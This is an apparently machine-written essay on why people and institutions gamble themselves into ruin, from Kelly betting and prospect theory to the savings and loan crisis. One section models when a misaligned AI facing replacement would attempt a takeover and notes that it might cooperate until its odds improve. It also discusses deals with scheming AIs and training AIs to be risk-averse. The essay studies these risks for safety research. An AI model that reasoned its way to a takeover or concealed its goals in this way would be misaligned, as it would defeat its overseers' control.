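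If the game has a fixed number of rounds, a risk-neutral agent makes no mistake by playing them all. It will almost certainly lose everything, but it has already taken that into account. If the game has no last round, there is no best plan, because however many rounds the agent plans to play, one more would have a higher expected value. If it therefore never stops, it is certain to lose everything eventually. As with the professor and the dean, choices that each look sensible leave the agent worse off than if it had done nothing.

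In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a different way to bet. Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction f of their current wealth in each round. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long game they win about 51% of the rounds, so the logarithm of their wealth grows on average by

0.51 log(1 + f) + 0.49 log(1 − f)

per round. This is largest when 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.02. The gambler should therefore stake 2% of their wealth each time. Growth is slow, since a typical gambler needs about 3,500 rounds to double their money, but they never lose everything.

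Larger stakes can ruin a typical gambler even though every bet is favourable. If gamblers stake 10% of their money each round, their expected wealth still rises by 0.2% a round, and after 1,000 rounds it is more than seven times the starting amount. But a few very lucky gamblers account for that average, and a typical one has lost about 95% of their money.

### Is Kelly betting a requirement of rationality?

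Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proved that in an endless game his gambler will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead. He wrote that the reason had nothing to do with how the gambler valued money. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, go further and argue that people should judge gambles by how fast they make wealth grow over time, because an expected value averages over parallel outcomes but a person lives through only one sequence of them. They therefore attribute Kelly's logarithm to the way wealth compounds and see no need for a utility function.

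The economist Paul Samuelson objected that an agent with a different utility function has no reason to maximize the logarithm of its wealth, as Kelly's method does, and that an agent may never reach the long run. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, illustrates the second point with a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each started with 1,000 and made 700 bets. Each bet had an expected gain of 14% of the stake. The median Kelly gambler finished with 17,269, but the unluckiest finished with 18. When the gamblers halved their stakes, the median fell to 8,043 and the worst result rose to 145. Ziemba agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory but defends Kelly's method as useful in many practical applications.

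Samuelson's objection refutes the claim that every rational agent must bet as Kelly recommended. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a certain number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. His method suits an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, or one that mainly wants to be ahead after a very long time. It also assumes that the gambler can reinvest their winnings. Kelly gave the example of a man whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. That man should choose the bet with the highest expected value, because a loss this week does not reduce what he can bet next week.

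### When does an AI have little to lose?

Now consider an AI that is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and expects them to replace it. It can either cooperate or try to take control. Let p be its chance of succeeding, V the value of success by its own goal, F the value of failure and C the value of cooperating. Trying to take control has the higher expected value if

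pV + (1 − p)F > C

If the developers will shut the AI down whether it cooperates or tries and fails, and it expects to achieve nothing afterwards, F and C are both zero. Any chance of success then makes the attempt worthwhile, just as even a poor bet was worth making for the traveller. But if cooperation would achieve a tenth as much as success, and failure would still achieve nothing, the AI needs a better than 10% chance of success.

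An AI that will be replaced may still have a lot to lose. If its goal is only to finish today's task, what happens tomorrow does not matter to it. If its successor will pursue the same goal, replacement may even help. A failed gamble can also be worse than a quiet shutdown, for example if the developers respond by undoing work the AI valued.

An AI that would gain from trying may still have a reason to wait. Suppose its chance of success is 5% now but would be 40% in a year. Waiting is better if the chance that it will still be running unchanged in a year is more than 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. A weak AI that is about to be replaced could therefore make an attempt that will probably fail. An AI that expects to keep running unchanged may cooperate for longer and act when it is more dangerous, so its good behaviour in the meantime would not show that its goals are harmless.

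How much the AI cares about the future also matters. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that gains from confronting people only if it gives enough weight to future rewards and would lose little from the confrontation compared with the risk of shutdown. A short-sighted AI will not give up rewards now to secure its future, even if that risk is considerable. But if it does want to take control, it is less willing to wait for a better chance. The model also implies that an AI with the right values would never start a conflict, but this follows from an assumption that such an AI would lose more from the conflict than it could possibly gain.

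### Offering the AI a better alternative

If an AI is dangerous because it has little to lose, its developers could give it something to lose. The creditors in the banking example did this when they paid the owners not to gamble. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. These AIs could help people stop more dangerous later ones. An AI that doubts that people will keep their promises will want better terms.

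People may be unable to offer a risk-neutral AI enough to keep it from attempting a takeover. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and the number of paperclips it can make is proportional to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe not to try. Even if they were willing to make that offer, the AI might not believe them.

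Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs to be *risk-averse* about resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra unit is worth less to the AI than the one before. Their main example uses the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails, so rebelling is worth 0.5. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised. Cooperating is better if

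0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

A payment of about $394 is enough, or roughly ten cents a day as a permanent wage if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. The AI values $394 almost as much as the whole universe. This preference is consistent, though it seems absurd. The AI's utility function meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the usual money pumps do not work on it. If it refuses a double-or-nothing bet once, it will also refuse a long series of them.

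But the AI must not be too risk-averse. An extremely cautious AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. A less cautious AI would have to be paid more to cooperate. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would have to be about $3.94 million.

### Objections to risk-averse AI

The main weakness is that the deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it puts the chance of successful rebellion at 51% and the chance of payment at 50%, no amount of money will persuade it to cooperate. Forethought accepts that such deals would probably fail with extremely powerful AIs, but hopes that less powerful AIs could first help to align the extremely powerful ones.

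A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might also go too far to avoid a catastrophe. It might refuse to take a very beneficial action because of a tiny risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to give an AI both this kind of risk aversion and the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

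One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that if weaker AIs never rebel, people will lose the warning that a failed rebellion would give. The reply was that an AI could reveal its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would provide a similar warning without the damage. Sceptics might find a paid confession less convincing than an actual attempt, but if people allowed an attempt, it might succeed.

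More basically, AIs may not have goals stable enough to bargain over. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about how coherent these goals are. Thornley and MacAskill do not expect any AI to follow their formula exactly, but they think a general preference for a likely wage over an unlikely victory would be enough.

### Can training make AIs risk-averse?

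Developers cannot safely let an AI practise on real chances to take over the world, so its caution has to carry over from much smaller gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then tested it with astronomically large sums. Training raised the share of tests in which it chose the cautious "cooperate" option from 2.45% to between 46% and 67%, depending on the training method. Even the best version chose something else about a third of the time.

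Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the desired character to models instead of showing them examples of correct choices. They wrote first-person descriptions, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four open models to behave as if they had been given the description. They then changed the form of the test, such as by hiding the gamble inside a longer task or replacing probabilities with words like "likely". With the best descriptions, the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on examples. But for the two Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of close decisions.

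All four models also came to prefer getting rewards sooner. This may reduce an AI's interest in a distant takeover, but it would make promises of future payment less attractive. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for work that is hard to judge, such as research on AI alignment. In their example, a five-year delay raises the necessary payment from $394 to $633 for an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year, and a more impatient AI would want a larger increase.

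Without special training, many models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and estimated the guaranteed amount each model valued as much as the gamble. For full-size OpenAI models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the study counts as fully risk-neutral. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose, so more capable models will not necessarily become risk-neutral. The study used only even odds, and the researchers warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model will do when it can act.

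## How do losses and pressure affect people, and does skill protect them?

People who have just lost money often take bets they would normally refuse, even when nothing important depends on winning it back. The traveller at the roulette table had a good reason to gamble, because it was her best chance of getting home. But chasing a loss at bad odds is self-defeating for someone who only wants more money. Distress and very high stakes can also lead people to make bad decisions. Intelligence and experience protect against some of these mistakes, but even leading professionals make others.

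### Why losses can make people reckless

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, found that people tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble, but take risks to escape a certain loss. They proposed that people judge an outcome by how far it is above or below a *reference point*, usually what they already have, and pay little attention to their total wealth.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the pattern in 25 graduate students. The typical student thought a 50% chance of winning $100 was worth only $36, but a 50% chance of losing $100 was no worse than losing $42 for certain. From choices like these, they estimated how much a gain or loss of x dollars matters:

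v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss

The exponent of 0.88 means each further dollar matters a little less than the one before, which Tversky and Kahneman call *diminishing sensitivity*. Losing $100 is about 1.84 times as bad as losing $50, instead of twice. The 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, so losing $50 matters 2.25 times as much as gaining $50.

Suppose someone has lost $50 at cards, and a friend offers a bet that will either win back the $50 or lose another $50. If the player still counts from where the evening began, refusing means a loss of $50. Accepting means no loss with probability p and a loss of $100 otherwise. The player accepts if

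(1 − p) × 2.25 × 100^0.88 < 2.25 × 50^0.88

The 2.25 is on both sides, so it cancels, leaving 1 − p < (1/2)^0.88, or p > 45.7%. The player will therefore accept a 46% chance of winning, even though the bet loses $4 on average.

Loss aversion has no effect here, because no outcome is a gain. The player takes the risk because of diminishing sensitivity combined with a reference point that has not moved since the loss. If the player accepted that the $50 was gone, the same bet would offer a gain of $50 or a loss of $50. Loss aversion would then matter, and the player would want at least a 69% chance of winning.

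Loss aversion also matters when a bet could carry the player past the reference point. A $100 bet would leave the player either $50 ahead or $150 behind, and under the formula the player needs at least a 53% chance of winning to accept it. The minimum is 49.4% for a $10 bet, which can't recover the whole loss. Of the three bets, the player accepts the worst odds on the $50 bet, which would exactly recover the loss.

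These figures leave out another part of the theory, which is that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of this effect, the player would accept the $50 bet at any chance of winning above about 36%. But because people overweight small probabilities, they usually pay to avoid a small chance of a loss.

The main findings have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the same patterns in most of them, though often weaker. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), Brown, Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that, on average, people weigh losses just under twice as much as equal gains.

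### Trying to break even

Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, asked people to imagine that they had just lost $30. Only 40% would then take an even bet to win or lose $9. But 60% chose a one-in-three chance of winning $30, which would cancel the whole loss, over a certain $10. They called this the *break-even effect*.

The value formula predicts that people will gamble in both cases, but many were cautious about the $9 bet. Thaler and Johnson suggested that a loss hurts more when it comes soon after another. A loss can therefore make people more careful in general but more reckless when they see a chance to break even.

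How people respond to a loss also seems to depend on whether they have settled it. In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) had participants make a series of bets and collected the losses from some of them partway through. Those who had paid took less risk afterwards, while those whose losses were still on paper took more. This fits the theory if paying makes people accept the loss and measure later gains and losses from their new position.

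It is harder to say whether chasing a loss is a mistake, since a person might care about finishing even. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) found that people who accepted a series of bets usually planned to continue if they were winning and stop if they were losing. But many did the opposite once they started playing, and investors at a brokerage showed a similar pattern. These people failed by the standard they had set before they lost anything.

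### Staw's investment experiment

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research. The other half learned that a previous executive had made this choice. All the students read five years of results in which either the chosen division declined while the other recovered, or the reverse. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

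The average amounts that they gave to the division that had received the first $10 million were approximately:

| Who made the first choice | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| A previous executive | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

The students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw concluded that people invest more in a bad decision to justify having made it. His experiment became the classic demonstration of *escalation of commitment*.

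However, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek point out in *Escalation Bias* (1993) that the students did not have enough information to work out which division would give the better return. A declining division might be hopeless, or it might be the one that most needed research. The experiment therefore showed that people made different decisions, but not that the students who reinvested were wrong.

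People's preferences may also explain the effect of responsibility. Someone who picked a division presumably had reasons to think it was promising, while someone who inherited another person's choice might have preferred the other division. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) tested this in *Preference-based escalation* and found that the effect largely disappeared among people who preferred the same option.

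Staw's result has also been hard to reproduce. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which he had found the strongest effect and saw no escalation. Armstrong and colleagues used his case materials with 365 students, but changed the subject from research to advertising or product design. In five of their seven comparisons, students reinvested less after bad results than after good ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

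*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) kept the original subject and also tested 365 people. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. The study left out a step in which Staw asked the students to explain their first choice in writing. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

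Most of these experiments used imaginary money. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) adapted the task to the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news if it came with a financial loss and they were responsible for the original investment. Escalation may therefore be real but depend on conditions that the simple version of the task does not always create. Researchers still use the design, and in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave it to a language model.

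### Sunk costs

A *sunk cost* is something already spent that nobody can recover. It should not affect later decisions, except as evidence about the future. If finishing a half-built bridge will cost $10 million and bring in $30 million, it is worth finishing whether the first half cost $5 million or $500 million.

For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) sold theatre season tickets to customers at either full price or a discount, chosen at random. Those who paid full price went to more plays over the next six months, although all the tickets covered the same plays. In a questionnaire, the researchers also described an aircraft company whose rival had just started selling a better plane. When the company had already spent 90% of the budget for its own plane, 85% of people would spend the rest, but only 17% would spend the same sum on such a plane when the company had spent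 nothing.

The aircraft question has a flaw, because a project that has used 90% of its budget is usually nearly finished. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied spending and completion separately. How close the project was to completion had a strong effect, but the amount already spent had little. Wanting to finish a nearly complete project can be reasonable, since the remaining cost is small compared with the benefit.

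*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) removed most of this ambiguity. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for one that was plainly better, but 23% kept the ticket they had earned, which was a dominated choice and therefore a mistake. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue things they own, whether or not they worked for them.

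Other replications have had mixed results. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, reproduced most of the earlier findings about money. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies of people's willingness to harm their own interests to avoid waste, and reproduced the results of two. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in imaginary scenarios but the reverse when they made real decisions. The evidence supports a real sunk-cost tendency, but it is weaker and less universal than its popularity as an example suggests.

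### Distress and high stakes

Strong emotions can have a similar effect to losses. Leith and Baumeister (1996), in *Why Do Bad Moods Increase Self-Defeating Behavior?*, made some participants embarrassed or angry and then offered them a choice of two lotteries. One gave a good chance of a small prize, and the other was a long shot at a bigger prize but was worth less on average. Upset participants were more likely to choose the long shot. Sadness did not have this effect, nor did physical arousal without a bad mood. The effect disappeared when the researchers made people weigh the pros and cons before choosing, which suggests that upset participants chose the long shot because they had stopped thinking carefully, not because they had come to want it more.

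These were small experiments, but later work on stress is consistent with their results. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 sets of results from 1,829 people. Stress made decisions slightly riskier and worse, by 0.17 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy and almost zero in the others.

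High stakes can also damage performance directly, which psychologists call *choking under pressure*. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues paid 87 people in rural India to play games that tested memory, creativity and motor skills. The top prize in each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group, and 400 rupees was about a typical villager's monthly spending. The group playing for the largest prizes did worst.

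In another of their experiments, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could earn up to $30 or up to $300 for a task. The larger reward made them faster at pressing keys, which required only effort, but worse at finding numbers that added up to ten. Trying harder may help with simple work but interfere with work that needs concentration.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) did not find the same damage in a larger experiment, reported in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*. They offered students in Nairobi bonuses worth more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that often mislead people. These students spent about 40% longer on the problems than students with ordinary bonuses, but they still made mistakes and did only slightly better, if at all. They had plenty of time and were mainly solving reasoning problems, which may explain why the pressure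 did not hurt their performance.

Professionals can also choke under pressure. *Performance Under Pressure in the NBA* (Cao, Price and Stone, 2011) studied free throws, which basketball players take unopposed from a fixed spot. In the last seconds of very close games, players shot 5% to 10% worse than normal. The decline was more likely among weaker free-throw shooters, so skill gave some protection. Players did not choke when the score was tied, even though those shots could also decide the game.

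### Does intelligence help?

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) compared American students' scores on university admission tests with their susceptibility to common biases. Higher-scoring students were better at some problems, such as judging whether an argument was logical when its conclusion was hard to believe. But they were about as likely as other students to let sunk costs or the wording of a question affect their decisions.

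Stanovich and West suggest that intelligence helps mainly when people notice that their first reaction might be wrong. In most experiments on sunk costs, each person sees only one version of the problem. Nothing prompts them to ask whether they would decide differently if the money had not been spent, so they don't use their ability to check their first reaction.

If this is right, a habit of questioning first impressions should matter more than raw intelligence. Psychologists measure this habit with the *Cognitive Reflection Test*, which uses problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

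Białek and colleagues found no link between how much people reinvested in a failing division and either their scores on this test or their skill with numbers. But their participants as a group did not escalate, so there may have been little bias for the test to predict. In Ronayne and colleagues' experiment with the lottery tickets, cognitive reflection and accumulated knowledge both helped predict who would keep the worse ticket, but the ability to solve unfamiliar problems did not.

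In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2022) offered real gambles to about 3,000 Americans from the general population. Only about half were loss-averse, and many of the others accepted bets that would lose money on average. People with higher cognitive ability were more likely to be loss-averse. People who gave losses less weight than gains were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered financial shocks.

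Most earlier studies used university students, who are unusually good at tests, so those studies may have made loss aversion look more universal than it is. However, *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) found, across five samples totalling 17,720 people, that those with more education, and more knowledge of the things they were choosing between, were less loss-averse.

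The two studies measured loss aversion in different ways, which may account for some of the disagreement. It is also unclear how loss-averse a very intelligent person should be, because moderate loss aversion can protect someone from unfair bets but also leads them to refuse good ones. The American survey suggests that ability may make people less likely to accept losing bets but more likely to refuse good ones.

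### Are professionals immune?

Tversky and Kahneman found that 156 money managers made inconsistent choices much as students did, even though professionals have more practice than the students in most experiments and more to lose from mistakes. In the first choice, most of the managers took a certain $25,000 over a gamble on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. The gamble paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35.

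The managers then faced the same choice, except that neither option paid anything if the change was below 30. This removed the same amount from both options in the same circumstances, so it should not have affected which was better. But 77% of the managers now preferred the chance of $75,000, and 53% switched from the safer option to the riskier one. Of 98 students who made similar choices about a football game, 46% switched.

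*Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2005) compared 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade with 64 students. In each round, participants could bet up to 100 units. They had a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times their stake and otherwise lost it, for an average gain of about 0.17 per unit staked.

Some participants saw the result of every round, while others saw only the combined result of three rounds at a time. Someone who checks every round sees a loss two-thirds of the time, but someone who checks only the total of three equal bets sees a loss 30% of the time. Students staked about 62 units when they saw combined results and 51 when they saw every round. Traders staked about 75 and 45, so seeing every round affected the professionals more than the students.

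The effect also appeared outside an artificial game. In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2016), Larson, List and Metcalfe ran a similar experiment with professional traders in a real market. Traders who saw prices less often invested 33% more in risky assets and made 53% more profit.

In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, Pope and Schweitzer (2011) looked for loss aversion among leading golfers. A golfer wins by taking the fewest strokes over a tournament, so every stroke counts equally. But each hole also has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need. Missing a putt for par feels like a loss, while missing one for birdie (one stroke under par) feels more like a missed gain.

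Pope and Schweitzer analysed more than 2.5 million putts and found that golfers made birdie putts about two percentage points less often than comparable putts for par. The gap remained after they adjusted for many other possible differences between the putts, such as golfers having learned less about the green when they putt for birdie. Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, compared scores on two holes that tournament organizers had changed from par five to par four. Golfers took fewer strokes when par was lower, although the holes were otherwise nearly the same.

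Professionals also chase losses. Coval and Shumway found that Chicago traders who lost money in the morning tended to take more risk in the afternoon (*Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, 2005). Smith, Levere and Kurtzman found that experienced players at high-stakes poker tables usually played less cautiously after losing a large pot (*Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, 2009). Both groups were much more skilled than beginners, but recent losses still affected their decisions.

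### When experience does help

Experience sometimes removes a bias almost completely. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), List gave people at a sports-card show one of two similarly valuable objects at random and let them exchange it for the other. Because the objects were assigned at random, about half the people should have wanted to trade. Nearly half of the professional dealers traded, but only about a quarter of the ordinary visitors did, probably because giving up what they had just received felt like a loss.

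Dealers might have been less biased before they entered the business, or biased dealers might have gone bankrupt. In a later experiment, List therefore gave randomly chosen collectors extra trading experience. They became more willing to exchange, which suggests that the experience itself reduced the bias.

*Do Investor Sophistication and Trading Experience Eliminate Behavioral Biases in Financial Markets?* (Feng and Seasholes, 2005) found a similar improvement among Chinese investors. Inexperienced investors were reluctant to sell shares that had fallen in value. This reluctance disappeared among investors who were both sophisticated and experienced, but they were still somewhat too eager to sell shares that had risen.

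People may also learn from a particular mistake. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester compared the effects of having persisted with a failing project and having given up too early on a promising one. For some managers, having persisted too long made them less inclined to persist with failing projects later.

The dealers and investors made similar decisions many times, and each result was easy to see. Someone who decides once in a career whether to cancel a major project gets much less practice. But this can't be the whole explanation, since golfers and traders also get constant feedback. They may keep their biases because the effect of each one is too small to notice. A golfer would need very many putts to detect a difference of two percentage points in success rate.

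### Ways to stop in time

People often plan to stop after a loss but then continue. One remedy is to make the plan binding. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) tested this in *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*. Investors who could set automatic orders in advance sold more of their losing investments. Reminding investors of the limits they had set did not work as well.

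Companies can do something similar by setting targets before a project begins and agreeing to reconsider if it misses them. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that minimum targets reduced commitment to a failing product, as did telling managers that their superiors would judge how carefully they decided instead of the result. It is now less certain that the second method works. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original procedure closely in 2021 but could not reproduce its effects.

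Another common suggestion is to give the next decision to someone who did not make the first. Staw's results support this, but failed replications of his work weaken the case. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organization and found that it helped only under some conditions. They also found that reducing the project's risk of failure did not reduce escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in which changing who was responsible had mixed results.

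A new manager may still favour the failing project because they would have chosen it too or because they feel close to the person they replaced. The old manager may also try to prevent the handover. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank that moved risky loans to closer supervision or a different manager. Moving a loan reduced escalation, but loan officers avoided these moves by delaying reports that a borrower had become riskier.

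Stopping rules can also make people give up too soon. Suppose a company has spent $90 million on a factory with a budget of $80 million, and needs another $10 million to finish it. If the factory will then earn $30 million, the project as a whole has been a bad investment, but cancelling it now would forgo a $20 million gain. A rule that stops every project when it exceeds its budget would cause this mistake. A safer rule would have someone independent compare the remaining cost with the expected earnings after an overrun, and require cancellation only if the cost is higher.

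## When do banks, firms and governments gamble away what they are trying to save?

Stopping rules help when the people in charge want to stop. In banks, companies and governments, decision-makers may have good reason to continue, because others will bear most of the damage. A decision that ruins an institution may therefore be sensible for whoever made it. To tell whether it was self-defeating, we need to know who made it, who lost, and what the decision-maker would have lost by stopping.

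### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as home mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, a thrift that had lent at 8% might have to pay depositors 12%. The industry lost more than $4 billion in 1981 and again in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, meaning they owed more than they owned, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits.

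A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the government fund that insured thrifts had only $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public, and many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Regulators therefore left most of these thrifts open and relaxed the accounting rules to make them look healthier. For example, if a thrift took over a failed one that had mortgages worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000, it could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the capital that the industry reported to regulators.

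Congress and several states also let thrifts make riskier investments, including loans to property developers for the full appraised value of a project. Congress had already raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000, so most depositors had little reason to care what a thrift did with their money. Even an insolvent thrift could attract deposits by offering slightly more interest. Empire Savings, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years, and failed in 1984. Healthy banks in Texas had to compete for the same deposits, so they paid at least half a percentage point more in interest.

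The officials were partly right, since interest rates fell in 1983 and many traditional thrifts became profitable again. But thrifts that were insolvent by a strict measure still held 35% of the industry's assets, and regulators let them grow. Many lent heavily to developers and lost the money when property prices collapsed. The FDIC puts the final cost at just over $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion.

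Comparing $25 billion with $160 billion exaggerates the effect of the delay, because any debt grows with interest if nobody pays it. Akerlof and Romer (1993) made a fairer comparison in *Looting* by estimating what the cleanup would have cost if every thrift had behaved like the more cautious ones after 1982. Their estimate, with interest up to 1993, was just under $60 billion, compared with an actual cost of $140 billion.

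Waiting was only part of the problem. Savings banks insured by the FDIC held similar mortgages and suffered similar losses. The FDIC also gave some of them time to recover, but it limited what they could do in the meantime and did not encourage them to grow out of trouble. Rescuing them cost about $7 billion from 1981 to 1986. The savings and loan industry was four times as large, so Akerlof and Romer suggest that the same approach would have cost about $28 billion there.

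Rapid growth could be a good bet for the owners of an insolvent thrift but was a terrible one for taxpayers, because limited liability meant the owners kept the profits if it succeeded and the insurance fund paid if it failed. The officials who allowed it avoided an unpopular expense and left most of the bill to their successors. The policy worked for several years if their main aim was to keep the problem out of the budget, but if they wanted to protect taxpayers, it was self-defeating, at least once they could see that insolvent thrifts were growing quickly.

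### Gambling or looting?

Gambling for resurrection does not explain everything the thrifts did. An owner who hopes that a risky loan will save the thrift has a reason to check the borrower's finances. But Akerlof and Romer point out that many thrifts kept poor records of their loans, and some did not even ask borrowers for an application. They argue that these owners were *looting*, which means taking as much money as possible out of a firm and leaving its debts to someone else.

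Let V be what a thrift is really worth, and M the most that its owners can pay themselves before it fails. The owners do best by running the thrift well if M is less than V, but by taking M and letting the thrift go bankrupt if M is greater. Owners who take M are looting rather than gambling, because they expect bankruptcy from the start instead of hoping to avoid it. Suppose V is $10 million, and a bad loan would let the owners report false profits and pay themselves $15 million, but would eventually lose $100 million. The owners gain $5 million by making the loan, and the insurance fund has to cover a shortfall of $105 million.

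Lax accounting made it easy to report false profits. In an example from the FDIC, a developer wants to borrow $1 million for two years, with interest of $240,000 and a fee of $40,000. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the extra $280,000 out of the loan. It can then report income from the project, and the developer cannot fall behind on interest for two years, even if the building is worthless. At Empire, developers and thrift owners sold land back and forth at rising prices, so that a friendly appraiser could use those prices to justify larger loans.

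Akerlof and Romer listed the thrifts where investigators had the strongest evidence of fraud and found that cleaning them up had cost about $54 billion. This is only a rough guide to the cost of looting, because it leaves out thrifts with no cost estimates and looting that investigators missed, but includes losses with other causes, some of which may date from the 1970s.

A study by Benjamin Esty found that 26.8% of thrifts owned by shareholders failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1% of *mutual* thrifts, which legally belonged to their depositors. The managers of a mutual could lose their jobs if a gamble failed, but had no easy way to keep the profits if it succeeded. This suggests that the owners' incentives mattered, although people who wanted to take risks may also have chosen to buy thrifts with shareholders. The comparison does not show how much of the damage came from looting,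 since gambling would produce the same difference. The FDIC concluded that fraud was not widespread at most thrifts, but that few had the expertise to lend to developers, so some of the owners who lost everything were probably just bad at the business.

### Barings

Nick Leeson could gamble with his employer's money because his employer did not know he was doing it. In July 1992 he began running the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank more than 200 years old. One of his main jobs was to profit from small differences between the prices of the same Japanese share-index contracts in Singapore and Osaka. This carried little risk, because he was supposed to match every purchase on one exchange with a sale on the other. But he also bet on whether prices would rise or fall, and hid the results in an account numbered 88888. Brown and Steenbeek report in *Doubling* that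 he opened this account two days after Barings joined the Singapore exchange.

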